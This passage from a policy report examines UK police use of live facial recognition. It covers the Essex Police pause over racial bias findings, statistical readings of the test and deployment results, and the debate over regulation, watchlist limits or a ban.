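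More audits of the same kind might not have revealed the problem, because an auditor who reads policies and interviews staff depends on what staff disclose. A legal duty to report known faults would help, as would giving the regulator the power to run its own test searches, which would have exposed the bias even if nobody had reported it. The ICO has since said that all forces should routinely test the software, training data and watchlists for bias.

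### Why Essex Police paused their cameras

Essex Police began using live facial recognition cameras in August 2024 and commissioned two studies of the software, made by Corsight. In the first, University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past police camera vans in Chelmsford. The cameras were significantly more likely to identify Black people who were on the watchlist than people on it from other groups, according to Wilding and Booth in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*.

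Essex Police say they paused the cameras after receiving this result and waited for the second study, by the National Physical Laboratory, which arrived three months later. The last deployment before the pause was on 26 August 2025. A later report, based on a company announcement, attributes the pause to the regulator's audit, but the audit did not take place until November.

| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
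|---|---|---|
| Method | actors walking past vans in Chelmsford | video from earlier tests of the London and South Wales software |
| People on the watchlist found, at a threshold of 55 | 50.7% | 89% |
| Differences between groups | Black people significantly more likely to be found | 94% of Black men and 86% of white men found, not statistically significant |
| False alerts | six people, four of them Black | one per 5,700 faces, with 18,000 images on the watchlist |

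The share of people found differed strikingly between the two studies, even though they tested the same product at the same threshold. Both studies reported that conditions such as lighting affect performance, so the Chelmsford figure may be a better guide to performance on an Essex street. If so, the cameras miss about half of the wanted people who pass, rather than about one in nine.

The force asked its independent data ethics committee what to do with the conflicting results. The committee advised it to consider both studies, ask the two teams together why their results differed, and plan regular tests (ecda, *Data Ethics Committee minutes*, 2025). Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, advised against a threshold above 55 because it would miss too many offenders.

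Essex Police resumed using facial recognition in April 2026 with the same threshold as before, 55. The supplier had changed its software, which it said was now better, and the force had changed its procedures, which now include quarterly reviews of stops by age, gender and ethnicity. But the force does not normally record the demographic make-up of its watchlists, so if a review finds that police stop one group unusually often, it will be hard to tell whether the software or the watchlist is responsible.

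The force also plays down one of the Cambridge findings by stating that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identifications. The Cambridge researchers noted that four of the six people misidentified were Black, compared with one in four participants, and thought this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If everyone had been equally likely to set off a false alert, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. Six people are too few to prove a bias, but the result justified a larger test of false alerts.

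#### The record since April

Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* gives the company's figures for the first 22 deployments after the pause. The cameras scanned 353,000 faces and produced 173 alerts, none known to be false. By the 3 ÷ n rule, the false alert rate is probably below one per 118,000 faces. This is a good result, but it does not show that the changes worked, because at the old rate of about one per 650,000 the force would still have had a 58% chance of seeing no false alerts.

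Police acted on 143 of the 173 alerts. Even if they confirmed the identity of all 143 people, the error rate for such alerts could still be as high as about 2%. If officers never established whether the other 30 were correct, the share of wrong alerts among the 173 is between zero and 17%. The true figure is probably near the low end, but an auditor would need the outcome of each alert to confirm this.

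The force's earlier paperwork shows why auditors should read the tests behind an assurance. In its impact assessment, the force described a threshold of 0.6 as fair to different groups, but Big Brother Watch pointed out that this number came from a test of another company's software.

### A stronger regulator, smaller galleries or a ban

#### Keeping the systems under a stronger regulator

The UK government wants police to keep using facial recognition under closer supervision. In November 2026 the Home Office proposed an independent watchdog that could seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology in extreme cases. Forces would have to use software that had passed independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. A legal code would set standards for the police, and a separate one would cover businesses such as shops. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement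 use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) adds that the new body would take over and expand the work of the existing overseers.

The best argument for this approach is that its benefits are available now and many of its faults can be fixed. Fixed cameras in Croydon led to 173 arrests in about six months, including people wanted for rape and kidnap. Better software has already narrowed the gaps in accuracy between groups on clear photographs, and a regulator with technical staff could require such upgrades everywhere. The government also cites a 10.5% fall in crime in the area from the previous year, but that comparison cannot show how much of the fall the cameras caused.

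William Webster, the current biometrics commissioner, supports the plan but wants more detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks who will decide whether a use is acceptable, how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise for audits. The plan's value depends on the answers. A watchdog that can only review policies would probably have missed the Police National Database bias, and one that must go to court for every suspension will act slowly.

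An auditor would also have to challenge the government's claims. The Home Office describes its new retrospective software, which forces can start using in 2027, as "without bias". The National Physical Laboratory's test supports a claim of much less bias, but not a claim of no bias, because error rates still differed between groups at a loose threshold.

#### Limiting galleries and purposes

Legal limits on whom police may search for, and on how many faces they may search against, would reduce errors even if the regulator was weak. In the laboratory's test of the Essex software, cutting the watchlist from 18,000 images to 1,800 reduced false alerts from one per 5,700 faces to one per 57,000, and the software still found 89% of wanted people. Limiting retrospective searches to serious crimes would leave fewer matches to check, so investigators could spend hours on each one.

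Zoë Garbett, a member of the London Assembly, has proposed allowing live facial recognition only for "the most serious and urgent crime purposes" and banning other uses by public authorities and the private sector. A letter from MOPAC (2026), the London mayor's policing office, quotes her proposal.

A smaller gallery leaves out some offenders, and police cannot always know in advance which photograph will solve a serious case. Limits on the purposes for which people can be listed also tend to loosen. In April 2026 Essex Police added missing people at medium risk to those they may put on a watchlist. There is a good case for looking for them, but there will be a good case for many other additions too, and together they can make the list too long to check properly. A numerical cap would be cruder but harder to weaken, because adding one person would mean removing another.

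#### Prohibiting some uses

Civil liberties groups object to live facial recognition even when it is accurate. Big Brother Watch argues that using it for general mass surveillance has no place in a democracy. In August 2026, it joined Liberty, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and five other groups in asking Nottinghamshire Police to halt a planned roll-out (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt Live*).

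Their strongest argument is about the people who match nobody. Essex Police scanned about 21,600 faces for each arrest in the period to February 2026. Improving the software would not reduce the number of people scanned, and a sample audit does not measure how being identifiable wherever they go affects them. Correct matches can be intrusive too. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The other 79 stops may have been accurate but led to no arrest.

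Supporters of the cameras reply that a scan is a small intrusion when it lasts a fraction of a second and the system immediately deletes the data of people who match nobody. They also say a ban would leave some dangerous people free. Big Brother Watch answers that the Cambridge research found no noticeable effect on crime during or after the Essex deployments. Better trials could narrow the disagreement about crime, but Parliament would still have to decide whether police should be able to check the identity of everyone in a street to find a few people.
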